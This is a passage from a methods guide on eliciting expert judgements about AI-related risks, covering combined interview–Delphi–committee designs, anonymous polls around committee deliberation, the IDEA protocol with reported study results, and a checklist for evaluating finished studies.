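The most thorough combination starts with perhaps 15 exploratory interviews, which organisers use to list the risks and word the questions. A Delphi study then shows how common each view is and where experts disagree. Finally, a committee examines the evidence behind the largest disagreements. For example, if the Delphi panel disagrees about how much laboratory skill AI can replace, the committee can start with that question.

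If the Delphi study is run first, readers can also compare its results with the committee's report. If the panel's median estimate of a risk is 15% and the committee calls that risk low, the committee has to explain the difference.

This design is expensive. The committee alone could cost more than $1 million, judging by the study of drug vials. But the earlier stages need not add much delay, because a university could conduct the interviews and the Delphi study during the six to nine months it often takes to arrange a government contract.

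Errors that participants share are the bias most likely to remain when methods are combined. If the interviewees, panel and committee all come from the same small community, one mistaken belief can pass through all three stages and look as if three separate groups had confirmed it. Organisers should recruit different people for each stage and report any overlap.

### Polling a committee before and after it deliberates

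A cheaper design adds two anonymous polls to an ordinary committee. Members first answer numerical questions after reading the evidence but before discussing it. They answer again after deliberating but before agreeing on the report's wording, because otherwise they might choose numbers to fit the text. The committee publishes both sets of answers without names in its report. This addresses Morgan's objection that forced agreement hides uncertainty, because members can sign a joint text while still showing how much they disagree.

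Suppose the 12 committee members are split evenly between 2% and 30% on an AI-enabled pandemic, as in the earlier example. A virologist then explains why one laboratory step remains difficult, and four of the six members at 30% lower their estimates to 10%. The mean falls from 16% to about 9%, and only two members are still above the programme's break-even point, down from six. The committee can also report which argument led the four to change their estimates.

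The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, an established protocol, comes close to this design. According to Hanea and colleagues, experts discuss a question and try to agree on a joint estimate, and in later versions the organisers use an average if the experts cannot agree.

How the chair opens the discussion may matter as much as the polls. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups had to pool their information to find the best job candidate. Some groups had first made a poster together, which got them used to agreeing, while others had debated a new tax law, which got them used to debating. Before discussing the candidates, 11% of members in both kinds of group chose the best one. Afterwards, 67% did so in the debate groups but only 22% in the poster groups. A chair should therefore ask for objections before asking for draft wording.

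Two polls of ten questions each, at ten minutes per question, would take 12 members a total of 40 hours, which is very little compared with the rest of a consensus study. But the polls may need extra internal review at the Academies, and they cannot correct a poor choice of members. In such a small group, members may also guess who gave which answer.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi study with a discussion between two private estimates. Researchers developed it after the Australian government asked for help with biosecurity decisions. Hemming and colleagues' guide describes four steps:

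1. **Investigate.** Experts study the questions, consult anyone outside the group if they wish, and give private estimates.
2. **Discuss.** They see everyone's estimates under code names. A facilitator asks what could make the true value higher or lower, and the experts compare evidence and clear up misunderstandings without trying to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second private estimate.
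4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the final estimates, usually as a simple average.

When the question is about a quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the range contains the truth. Organisers then convert all the ranges to the same level of confidence so that the experts can compare them. If L, B and U are the lowest, best and highest values, C is the expert's confidence and S is the common level, the new range runs from

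B − (B − L) × S/C to B + (U − B) × S/C.

Suppose a virologist expects 15% of novices to grow a virus and is 60% confident that the figure lies between 5% and 35%. Scaled to 80% confidence, her range is about 2% to 42%. She can change this range in the second round if it does not match what she believes.

For a single event, such as a catastrophe by 2030, experts give only a lowest, highest and best estimate of its probability. Hanea and colleagues recommend using just the best estimate in later calculations, because critics argue that upper and lower limits on such a probability have no clear meaning. Asking for the limits is meant to make experts consider how they might be wrong, an idea they call sensible but insufficiently tested.

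Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a destructive starfish. Of 76 participants in eight groups, 58 completed both rounds, and the researchers later learned the answers to 13 questions. Among the 44 people who changed a best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards. Some of the largest gains came from correcting mistakes, as when one participant explained during the discussion that their entry of 60 starfish should have been 0.6. But when a group's average changed, it typically moved closer to the truth only about half the time.

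Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, asked 25 people, mostly psychologists early in their careers, whether 25 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The average forecast was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the findings. After discussion, 254 individual estimates improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. These results are encouraging, although in earlier research a simple survey gave the right prediction for 86% of a different set of 21 findings.

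Neither test included groups that revised their estimates without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions twice. Hanea and colleagues know of no large enough experiment that compares IDEA with the Sheffield framework or Cooke's method.

According to Hemming and colleagues' guide, preparation takes two weeks to four months, and the two rounds take another two to six weeks with 10 to 20 experts and up to about 30 questions. The reef study needed only five weeks, a conference call, emails and electronic forms. Each participant in the replication study spent about half an hour per finding, or more than 12 hours in total.

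Discussion does not stop participants from anchoring on their own first answers. In the reef study, participants typically changed their best guess on only three of the 13 questions. The guide advises organisers to exclude people who leave after the first round. Including them made the reef study's results slightly worse, but most had left because they were busy. On an AI risk panel, the people who leave may instead be those who disagree with the majority, so organisers should publish the results both with and without them.

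IDEA suits the planned trial of novices well because the trial's results will eventually show which experts' estimates were right. When experts estimate the probability of a catastrophe, the discussion could at least reveal that they have different kinds of harm in mind.

### A checklist for a finished study

If a study fails either of the first two checks, readers should not use its numbers, although the reasons it gives may still be useful. Of the last three checks, one applies only to Delphi studies, the next only to committees, and the last to both.

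- **Question.** The study defines the event, the threshold and the deadline, and everyone who answered understood them in the same way.
- **Facts and values.** Readers can tell which conclusions depend on evidence and which depend on what the experts consider important.
- **Experts.** The organisers explain how they chose people, how many declined and who had a financial interest in the result.
- **Independence.** The experts recorded their own views before they heard anyone else's. If a committee did not do this, its agreement is weaker evidence.
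- **Disagreement.** The report shows the full range of views, including those of people who left, and explains what divides them.
- **Delphi procedure.** The organisers set the rule for consensus in advance and published the questionnaires, the feedback and the results of every round.
- **Committee report.** The text answers the whole statement of task, supports each finding with evidence and avoids conclusions that would be true at almost any probability.
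- **Date.** The report says when the experts stopped collecting evidence or giving estimates, which AI systems they considered and what new result should change the conclusion.
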